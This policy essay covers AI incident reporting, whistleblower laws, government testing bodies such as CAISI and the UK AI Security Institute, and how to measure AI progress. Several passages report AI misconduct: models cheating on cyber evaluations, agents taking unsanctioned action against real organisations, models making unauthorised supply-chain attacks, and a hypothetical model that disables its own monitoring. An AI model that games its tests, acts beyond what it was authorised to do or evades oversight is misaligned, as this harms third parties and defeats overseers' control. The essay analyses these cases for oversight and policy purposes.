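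American aviation law lets families sue an airline after a crash, but they can't use the safety board's report on the accident as evidence in a claim for damages. They have to prove their case from other sources, so investigators can publish what they learn without deciding who pays.

That compromise works because everyone knows when an airliner has crashed and whose it was. The maintainers of RubyGems did not know for four months whose agents had flooded their registry. If OpenAI had told a government in confidence and the government had kept the secret, the maintainers would have had nobody to sue. A confidential reporting system for AI would at least need to tell victims who caused the harm.

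## Protecting employees who report dangers

Employees can tell officials about problems that a company has not published and does not count as incidents. In September 2026, the New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had warned that the company was supervising its model tests poorly, and that executives had rejected the warnings because they did not want to delay releases (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A dismissed warning is not an incident under any of the reporting rules, and an auditor who checks documents might never hear of it.

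Employees who speak up also make it harder for a company to hide an incident it should have reported. Suppose a company cares only about money and faces a $600 million fine for staying silent. If whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery from 20% to 50%, the most an incident could cost the company and still be worth reporting would rise from $150 million to $600 million.

Legislators became interested in AI whistleblowers largely because of a dispute at OpenAI in 2024. The company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter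 claiming a "right to warn" the public. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were still legal.

### What a whistleblower law has to settle

The table compares California's SB 53, the EU's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive (which has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026), and a bill now before the US Congress.

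| | California SB 53 | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | EU Whistleblowing Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors of any company | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, job applicants and volunteers |
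| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A violation of federal law, a poor response to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI | A breach of the AI Act or of other EU laws on the directive's list |
| To whom | The attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and managers or colleagues who can act | The company or public authorities, and the public in limited cases |
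| Must someone have broken a law? | No, if the risk is catastrophic | No | Usually, though defeating a law's purpose also counts |
| Remedies for retaliation | Court orders and legal fees, besides remedies under other state laws | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Reinstatement and back pay, with some differences between countries |
| Reward | None | None | None |

All three protect people who turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds for their report. Otherwise an employee would have to finish an investigation alone before telling anyone.

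Proving retaliation is often harder than proving the original complaint. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections were unrelated to the dismissal. She denies the accusation. Outsiders can't tell who is right, so the burden of proof matters a great deal. Under SB 53, an employee must show that reporting probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then show, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. The federal bill uses a similar rule.

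According to the full text published by AGORA, SB 53 also requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report problems inside the company, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. The company need not show a report to a director accused in it. A judge can order temporary relief while a case continues, such as letting an employee stay in the job. Safety staff may report dangers from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, but the company must report incidents only for models above the computing threshold.

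### The federal bill in December 2026

Senator Chuck Grassley, two other Republicans and three Democrats introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It has attracted broad support, including a letter from 22 whistleblower and AI groups, described in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* from Grassley's office. But it has not become law. The bill was referred to a Senate committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows no further action as of June 2026. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

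In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the defence bill. Because Congress passes a defence bill every year, this gave the protections their best chance of a vote. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The whistleblower protections will take effect only if they are in the final text that both chambers approve.

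A third proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, would make the leading state rules against retaliation national, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). If none of these proposals passes before Democrats take over the majority in January, supporters will have to start again. The change in majority might not matter much, since the bill already has sponsors from both parties. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports one industry group's hopes for the new Congress.

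### An engineer outside the safety team

Suppose an engineer who maintains servers for an AI company in San Francisco discovers that the logging system loses a tenth of the records of what the company's internal agents do, so an agent could attack an outside network without anyone noticing. Nothing has happened yet, the company's published safety plan doesn't mention these records, and no law requires them. The engineer's manager promises to fix the fault after the next release, but the engineer thinks that is too late.

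SB 53's special protection would not cover this engineer, whose job does not include assessing or managing safety risks. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but it mainly protects reports of illegal acts, and the engineer has none to report. If the company had promised in its safety plan to keep complete records, losing them would violate SB 53 and the engineer could report it safely. A vague safety plan therefore reduces both what a company must comply with and what its staff can report.

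SB 53 would protect a member of the safety team who reported the same fault only if they had reasonable cause to believe that it could contribute to a catastrophe as the law defines one. The engineer could pass the information to such a colleague, but SB 53 would not protect the engineer for doing so.

The federal bill, if it passed, would do much more for the engineer, because it covers every employee and doesn't require a broken law or a catastrophe. Its weakness is that it protects people who report a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, which might not cover the engineer because the manager has promised a repair. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that an employer could point to almost any response, however superficial, and claim that the employee had no protection. They want Congress to delete the phrase and protect reports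 of the danger itself, as the law for federal employees already does. That seems clearly better, since the engineer would otherwise have to prove both that the fault was dangerous and that the company's plan was inadequate.

Courts have interpreted "substantial and specific danger" for decades in cases about federal employees. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told The Washington Post that a shortage of officers was making a road near the capital less safe. The government fired her the following year. A federal appeals court said that judging such a danger means considering how likely the harm is, when it might happen and how bad it would be. Chambers got her job back in 2011. Her case suggests that the engineer could meet the standard without predicting a catastrophe, but might wait years for the result.

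Protection under European law would depend first on the engineer's contract. Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to the directive for people working in AI, explain that it covers people whose working relationship comes under EU law, wherever they live. The directive would therefore not protect an engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract, even if the company sold the model throughout Europe.

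An engineer in Dublin would have a better chance. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a fault that is legal in California might break the law in Europe. If it didn't, the engineer could rely on the directive's definition of a breach, which includes acts that "defeat the object or the purpose" of the rules, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. A court might accept that leaving agents unmonitored defeats the purpose of a law on AI safety. But Koivula and Koch warn that nobody knows whether the protection covers risks that come only from using a model inside the company, as this one does.

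Either engineer could still write to the EU's AI Office through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, an anonymous reporting service for people with a professional connection to a developer. Officials can ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report. Anonymity may help somebody whose employer is in California more than a legal remedy would, although it gives little protection when only three people knew about the fault.

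The directive also protects people who go public after the authorities have failed to act within three months (six in exceptional cases), or without waiting if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent. SB 53 and the federal bill have no such provision. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who trained models at Anthropic, resigned on social media in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Neither American measure was written for a public warning like this one about the companies' whole strategy.

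### Did California weaken its law?

The journalist Jason Winshell made the harshest criticism of SB 53's protections in the San Francisco Public Press. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), he reported that legislators had weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry. In December, he wrote in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted.

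Defenders of SB 53 can argue that it gave safety staff extra rights without taking any from other employees. Its text states that employees outside the safety team keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, including the right to report violations of SB 53 itself. For example, an accountant who learns that the company has lied about its safety plan can tell the attorney general.

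That is a good answer for violations, but it doesn't help with dangers that break no law, and people outside the safety team may see those first. The engineers who run a company's servers, for example, know what its agents are doing on the network. The narrow definition also gives a company some control over who qualifies, since the company writes the job descriptions. Winshell is right that most people at an AI company gain little from the law, though "illusion" is too strong a word because safety staff do benefit.

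### What retaliation costs

The usual remedy for a dismissed employee is back pay, which works badly when much of the pay is in shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures showing median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, roughly half of it in shares. If an engineer with that pay wins a case after a year out of work, double back pay based on salary alone would be about $557,000, which only replaces the lost earnings. If the court also counts shares, the award would be about $1.1 million. American courts have not settled whether to count shares, and one recently held that stock options are not wages.

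Gitau and colleagues also want the federal bill to protect people whose right to live in the United States depends on their employer, and outside evaluators who test a company's models. A company could punish these evaluators by withdrawing their access. Both additions are sensible. Gitau and colleagues come from two organisations that campaign for stronger protection, so their long list is not surprising. Some items on it, such as prison for managers who retaliate, would make the bill harder to pass.

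### Evidence from finance and health care

The record of protection without rewards is rather discouraging. After the accounting fraud at Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of public companies who reported fraud. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, often because the person worked for a subsidiary of the public company. Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries. Richard Moberly found in 2007 that only 3.6% of employees had won at the first stage during the law's first three years. These figures don't measure how many people reported fraud only because the law protected them.

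The evidence for rewards is stronger. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and reported in 2010 that employees revealed 41% of cases in health care but only 14% elsewhere. A federal law pays people a share of the money when they expose fraud against the government, which is a major customer of health care companies. The industries differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said their employers had fired them, forced them out or greatly changed their duties.

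Rewards may also prevent misconduct. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Koivula and Koch report that its programme has led to more than $6.3 billion in penalties since 2010, though the SEC might have discovered some of those cases anyway. In a better test, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies that the programme newly exposed to paid whistleblowers with companies that already faced similar state laws. They estimated in 2022 that the programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%.

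Paying for reports also attracts useless ones. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. An AI office with a few dozen staff could not read that many.

Copying the SEC's programme would also achieve little under California's present law. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a 30% reward would be at most $300,000, much less than a year's pay for the engineer at Anthropic. A $600 million fine under the EU's rules could fund a $60 million reward even at 10%. But neither scheme would reward the engineer who found the logging fault, because there is no fine when a danger breaks no law. A government that wanted to reward such reports would need a separate fund and someone to decide how much to pay for each warning.

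### Misconduct and danger

People with the product view have reason to support protecting whistleblowers, since they expect most harm to come from companies and users. An employee may know that a company has hidden complaints about its chatbot's medical advice, or sold a hospital a tool that failed its tests. If the employee reports this, officials can enforce existing law without inspecting every company. LawAI calls such protection "minimally burdensome", and it requires very little of a company that doesn't punish employees for reporting problems.

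For people with this view, the federal bill is more useful than SB 53. It covers any employer that develops or uses AI, and it would protect someone who reported a faulty sepsis tool, which SB 53's definition of catastrophe leaves out. Some of the benefit in Europe may be delayed. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU has postponed many duties for high-risk AI until December 2027, and employees can't report breaches of those duties before they apply.

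People who see AI as an autonomous agent support the same protection because a company's staff may be the only people who see an AI system begin to behave dangerously. They especially need it to cover dangers that arise without wrongdoing. A company could follow its safety plan, answer every question honestly and still train a model that hides what it is doing. A law that protects only reports of wrongdoing would not protect an employee who reported this.

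The two groups may therefore disagree about what counts as a reasonable belief. Suppose a model has twice disabled its own monitoring during a test. An employee with the agent view could see this as a substantial and specific danger to the public, while a colleague with the product view might call it a software fault and regard a report to Congress as a leak of trade secrets. Officials can assess a report of lawbreaking by comparing the company's conduct with a rule, but to assess a report of a dangerous model they have to judge the model itself, and they may need to test it.

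## Government capacity to test AI models

A government that wants to judge an AI model for itself needs early access to the model, experts who can build a hard test, and somebody who will act on the result. Britain has most of this, but the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, has much less.

### What a public evaluator needs

To test AI models, governments most need access to them. Officials can test a model after release, as any customer can, but testing it earlier gives them time to warn people before criminals can use it. Officials also need a version, not offered to customers, without the refusals and filters that limit what the model will do. These safeguards can hide an ability without removing it, and they no longer protect anyone if a thief copies the weights or a user gets around them. Unless the model's weights are open, the company decides whether to provide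 a version without safeguards.

Designing the test takes a lot of skilled work. To measure hacking ability, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack without help. Specialists have to make the network realistic, run the model on it many times and then study the records of what it did. The last step is easy to neglect, but a model that cheats can get a high score without having the skill that the testers wanted to measure. In July 2026, *Updates on AISI's work* reported cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations.

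Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, but testing with too little can still give the wrong result. AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes which tasks it can solve, so an evaluator limited to short runs will tend to underestimate what a model can do.

Some of the knowledge needed to test AI models exists only inside government. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, lists classified intelligence, expertise in weapons of mass destruction and secure computing facilities as public assets. An official with access to secret files on biological weapons can recognise a dangerous answer that an outside biologist might miss. But Khan points out that agencies would need security clearances and ways of sharing data that don't yet exist in usable form, and that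 arranging these may be harder than gathering the intelligence.

Public testing bodies also have to contain the models they test, because they can cause the same kind of incident that OpenAI caused in July 2026. That year, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. In October it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack (an attack through software or services that other people rely on). It also described changes to its security and said that work remained.

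Testing AI models is of little use unless the results reach someone who can act on them. A cybersecurity agency can tell hospitals to fix their systems, and a regulator with the right powers could delay a release.

### CAISI and the UK institute in late 2026

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Commerce Department agency that mostly works on measurement and technical standards. Under President Biden it was called the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI, and by November 2026 had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Most policy proposals from 2026 call it CAISI.

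| | CAISI (United States) | AISI (United Kingdom) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About $80 million |
| Head | Acting director since July 2026 | Chief executive, Henry de Zoete |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with most frontier companies | Voluntary agreements with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft |
| Power to demand a model or stop its release | None | None |
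| Publication of results | Stopped by August 2026 | Frequent |

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, is the source for the American budget, which it puts at about one-eighth of the British budget. At an Anthropic engineer's median pay of about $557,000, $10 million would employ about 18 people and leave nothing for computers or an office. Government salaries are much lower, so CAISI can afford more people, but it has to persuade them to give up most of what a company would pay.

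Congress has moved towards giving CAISI more money and a firmer legal basis. In June 2026, a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate law. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" it could hire. The $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress wants would roughly match what Britain already spends.

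The British government established AISI in 2023. By May 2024 the institute's technical team had more than 30 researchers, and in about two years it studied more than 30 frontier systems. Beyond catastrophic risk, it has published studies of fraud, of what chatbots tell voters, of how AI persuades people and of how much AI helps office workers. People who see AI as a product have particular reason to value these studies. In July 2026 the two institutes published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

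### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, without human help.

The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The AI Security Institute (AISI) needed five months to design, build and secure it. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak route that the testers had planted for models to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this range had stronger security and no planted route.

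| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run took the five hours mentioned in the title and cost about $50. An unrelated fault stopped a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

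Progress had been fast since the spring. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier range with weak defences and a planted route, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy. A model with a 78% success rate would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of doing that, so Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is probably higher than 78%.

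Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one would be. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main ones:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.
- The network had automated defences but no security team watching it.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an intruder with a foothold would.
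- The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models less to search, but also fewer ways in.

A policymaker can conclude that these models can plan and carry out a new attack on a fairly well-defended network, and that money is no longer much of an obstacle, since 100 attempts at the median cost would come to about $17,000. AISI's result also supports OpenAI's own assessment. OpenAI gives a model its highest cyber rating, "Critical", if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. AISI's result is evidence for the second ability.

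The test doesn't show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company. It also doesn't show whether the model could avoid detection, because nobody was trying to detect it. And it can't show that OpenAI's models are more dangerous than its competitors' models, because AISI hasn't yet tested those on Zero Energy.

How much the missing safeguards matter depends on the purpose of the test. A bank worried about ordinary criminals would want to know how the public version behaves with its safeguards. But a company may run a model internally without the restrictions it places on customers, and somebody who downloads an open-weight model can often remove its safeguards. People who see AI as an autonomous agent therefore have good reason to look at the result without safeguards.

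AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling". Once a model succeeds on every attempt, a test can measure further improvement only through time and cost, and two models reached that limit the first time AISI used the range. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure also offers limited reassurance, because AISI said the model might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different instructions.

### Three designs for the same testers

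In June 2026, the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic each put forward a way for the US government to use this kind of testing.

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, issued in early June, relies on companies to submit models voluntarily before release. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published on 2 June, would make testing by CAISI compulsory but would not let CAISI block a release. If CAISI missed a deadline, the company could release the model. On 10 June, Anthropic published a framework that would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails its tests. The framework is based on the FAA, the American aviation regulator, which must certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers and can ground it later.

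| | White House order | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies submit models? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can the government stop a release? | No | No | Yes |
| Can it reverse one? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the design need a new law? | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose CAISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra that November and got the same result as AISI a few days before launch. Under the White House order, CAISI could have warned OpenAI and other government agencies, but only if OpenAI had agreed to the test. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the company couldn't have refused the test but could still have launched on schedule. Under Anthropic's framework, officials would have had to decide whether the public version was safe enough to release. The Zero Energy result wouldn't have been enough to decide this, because it came from a version without safeguards. Officials would also have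 needed to test the safeguards and have a standard for how strong they had to be.

A compulsory test can have some force even if the government cannot block a model's release. The blueprint also says that companies should be liable for severe harms, with no blanket protection from lawsuits. A company that released a model after a bad result might later have to explain that decision to a court. But Khan observes that the blueprint states liability as a single principle and leaves the details to legislators. The blueprint never defines "severe risk", which its rules on testing and liability depend on.

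The deadline makes CAISI's budget unusually important. Khan estimates that there are about five frontier developers. If each released four models a year and a full evaluation took one team two months, CAISI would need four teams to keep up with the 20 models. With two teams, it would finish 12, and the same law would let the other eight reach the public without a full evaluation.

Under OpenAI's design, a slow evaluator does the companies very little harm. A power to block releases with no deadline would delay those eight models, so their developers would have a strong reason to ask Congress to give CAISI more staff. OpenAI has asked for a better-funded CAISI, but a law should not depend on every company continuing to do so.

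American drug regulation suggests that deadlines can be risky for a regulator with the power to block products. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data, but if the finding is correct, a deadline can weaken a review even when the reviewers finish on time.

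### Testing as a warning and testing as a gate

For those who see AI as a product, a test is mainly useful as a warning. On the day AISI published its result, the NCSC told organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress had changed the risks they face. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency advised them to expose fewer systems to the internet and to fix known flaws within hours. These steps would also help against human hackers.

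Warnings are more useful when they come early. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability between mid-March and mid-June 2027. Organisations would have until then to prepare for attackers whose access to such a model no company can cut off. AISI cautions that its measurement doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

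Britain used only part of this time. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model on 17 November. The public warning came two weeks later. OpenAI had disclosed its own "Critical" rating at launch, and officials may have warned some organisations privately, but most organisations learned of the government's findings only after the model was on sale. Testing before release helps the public prepare only if the results also come out early.

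In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay replying to Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan say that voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time if governments do it well. They place it low on a scale of how "extraordinary" a government intervention is. Interventions rank higher if they restrict people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, burden companies for what others might do with their products, or bypass the normal lawmaking process. Kapoor and Narayanan are more sceptical of requiring approval for each release. Because open models are only months behind, they expect such controls to achieve little unless governments keep extending them, eventually to open-weight models and to what researchers may publish.

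By these criteria, Anthropic's framework is a much heavier intervention than the White House order in two respects, because it could stop a release before anyone suffers harm and would burden the developer for other people's crimes. It does better on the third criterion, because Congress would have to pass it, whereas a president can issue or revoke an executive order alone. Opponents of licensing also defend voluntary testing. In the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, responded to officials who wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug". He argued that CAISI's agreements already give the government an early alert and some independent check on companies' claims.

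People with the agent view may want to use the same test to decide whether a model can be released, because a warning to hospitals doesn't address the main danger if a model might escape control and resist correction. But a test used to block releases must be more accurate than one used to issue warnings. Suppose a government tests 20 models a year, two of which are dangerous, and its test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. On average, it would block 1.6 dangerous models and 1.8 safe ones each year, so more than half of the models it blocked would be safe.

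If a failed test leads only to a public warning, wrongly failing a model does little harm, since some organisations will just repair their systems sooner than they needed to. If models must pass the test before release, each wrong failure delays a useful product and may end up in court. The 0.4 dangerous models that pass each year are also a bigger problem when approval is required, because customers may treat it as proof that a model is safe.

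Requiring tests only before public release would also miss much of what worries people who see AI as an agent. It would not have covered the internal model behind most of the damage to Hugging Face, and it would not cover recursive self-improvement. To stop either, the government would have to test models before their makers used them internally, which is closer to licensing development than to certifying aircraft. Officials also could not recall an open-weight model the way the FAA grounds an airliner.

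### Dependence on the companies

A company could give CAISI or AISI a weaker version of its model. Both institutes also rely on the companies' goodwill, so, like the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, they have a reason to soften what they publish.

The public record gives some reason to doubt that AISI has done so. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Less than two months later, OpenAI still gave AISI a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release. AISI also published its investigation of Mythos 5's misconduct while continuing to work with Anthropic. These cases are encouraging, but they involve companies that have chosen to cooperate, and outsiders can't tell what a less willing company would do. A legal duty to provide access, as in OpenAI's blueprint, would make evaluators less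 dependent on good relations with companies.

Governments with their own capacity to test AI models would still depend on AI companies' knowledge. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop its testing methods together with developers. There are no agreed ways to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and most of the people who could invent them work for the companies. But a company that helps write a test can steer it towards things its models do well. Khan warns that a body free to revise its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party involved. She proposes requiring public consultation and a stated reason for every change to a binding rule. She also thinks that because there are only about five developers to assess, a government-run service could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

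The FAA, the aviation regulator that Anthropic takes as its model, let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX on its behalf. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about a flight control system that contributed to crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. The FAA had the power to ground the aircraft, but used it only after China and the European Union had barred it from flying. Officials can't make good use of a power to block if they don't know what they are approving. Still, the FAA kept the aircraft grounded in the United States for 20 months, until Boeing had changed it, which a purely advisory body could not have done.

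### Hiring and political control

Governments hire slowly. The US federal government has recently taken about 100 days on average to fill a job, and a security clearance can add months. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 131 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, so an agency that advertised for an extra tester when Sol came out might have had one only shortly before Astra's release.

Special hiring powers would help, as would removing the cap on experts that Obernolte questioned. AISI's quick growth shows that a government can recruit technical people if it decides to. Hiring from AI companies is often fastest, but it makes regulatory capture more likely. The American centre has struggled even to keep a leader. The administration hired and fired a director within days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the director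 of NIST, Arvind Raman, has since done both jobs.

Political control is a more serious worry because outsiders may not notice it. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the centre no longer published its results. Others reply that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, which it needs. That may be true, but White House attention doesn't help hospitals that never see the centre's results.

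The danger also grows with the evaluator's powers. A president can silence a body that can only publish, but could use one that can block releases to punish a company the president dislikes. Kapoor and Narayanan share Winter and Bullock's concern about the government's dispute with Anthropic, which officials designated a supply chain risk. Anthropic still wants the government to have the power to block releases, including Anthropic's own. Congress could reduce the danger by giving CAISI's director a fixed term, requiring the centre to publish its results on a set schedule and letting companies appeal to a court.

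Foreign institutes offer some protection in the meantime. When CAISI stopped publishing, Britain's AISI kept testing American models and reporting what it found. But AISI can test them before release only as long as American companies agree, and its warnings have no legal force in the United States.

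## Measurements that could tell which view is right

A testing institute can show that a model is able to break into a practice network, but that result doesn't show how many companies will use the model, how often it will fail them, or how much it will help its makers build the next one. People with the two views disagree mainly about these questions, so better measurement is the shared policy that addresses their dispute most directly, and a good enough measurement could change somebody's mind. The other four policies help people notice and limit harm while the dispute continues.

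### Four quantities

"AI progress" can mean at least four things, and the two views lead to different predictions about each.

| Quantity | Product view predicts | Agent view predicts | Evidence against the product view | Evidence against the agent view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability on tests | High scores that reveal little about real jobs | High scores that lead on to automated AI research | Companies replace whole professions soon after AI masters the tests | AI masters the tests, but researchers still can't hand over their work |
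| Reliability in ordinary work | Simple errors persist for well over ten years | Developers probably fix them within ten years | AI runs errands and businesses unsupervised by the early 2030s | Simple errors are still common after 2035 |
| Diffusion through the economy | Decades, at a different speed in each industry | Gradual until strong AGI, then very fast | Many industries replace workers at once | Diffusion stays slow even after strong AGI |
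| Speed-up of AI research by AI | Gradual, with limits set by the world outside the laboratory | Each gain brings the next one sooner | Full recursive self-improvement | AI does most research tasks and progress hardly speeds up |

A result helps to decide between two views only if it is much less likely under one than under the other. The slow spread of AI so far is weak evidence against the agent view, because the AI Futures Project also expects AI to spread gradually until somebody builds strong AGI.

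An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. If slow economic growth in 2027 had a 95% chance on the product view and an 80% chance on the agent view, seeing it should move an undecided person only from 50% to 54% in favour of the product view. If a tripling in the speed of AI research had a 5% chance on the product view and a 50% chance on the agent view, seeing it would move the same person to 91% in favour of the agent view. The speed of AI research is therefore the most informative of the four quantities in the near term, but it is also the hardest to observe from outside.

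### What a high score means

A test has *construct validity* if it measures what people say it measures. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. The exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, and language models are best at recalling material from their training data. Much of a lawyer's work is more like preparing a court filing, where good lawyers disagree about strategy and there is no answer key. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, in general, the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles professional work. They argue that the only sure way to learn whether a product is useful is to build it and try it with professionals.

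In November 2025, both groups expected AI to match or beat human experts on every task in most existing benchmarks within a few years, but they disagreed about what that would show. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the joint essay in Asterisk that a system could fix the software bugs in the SWE-Bench benchmark better than any person and still be unable to replace a software engineer. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The AI Futures Project's members agree that there is a gap between scores and usefulness, but think it is smaller. They treat RE-Bench and HCAST, two benchmarks of research and software tasks, as important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated.

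A better test than benchmark saturation would be to measure the gap between how well AI does on tasks a computer can score and how well it does on tasks that need judgement. Both sides predicted that AI would saturate more benchmarks, so further saturation won't show which view is right.

METR has started to do this. Its best-known measure, the *time horizon*, rates a model by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. By March 2026 the strongest models could do most of METR's tasks. METR (2026) warned that its estimates had become more sensitive to choices in the analysis, and that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

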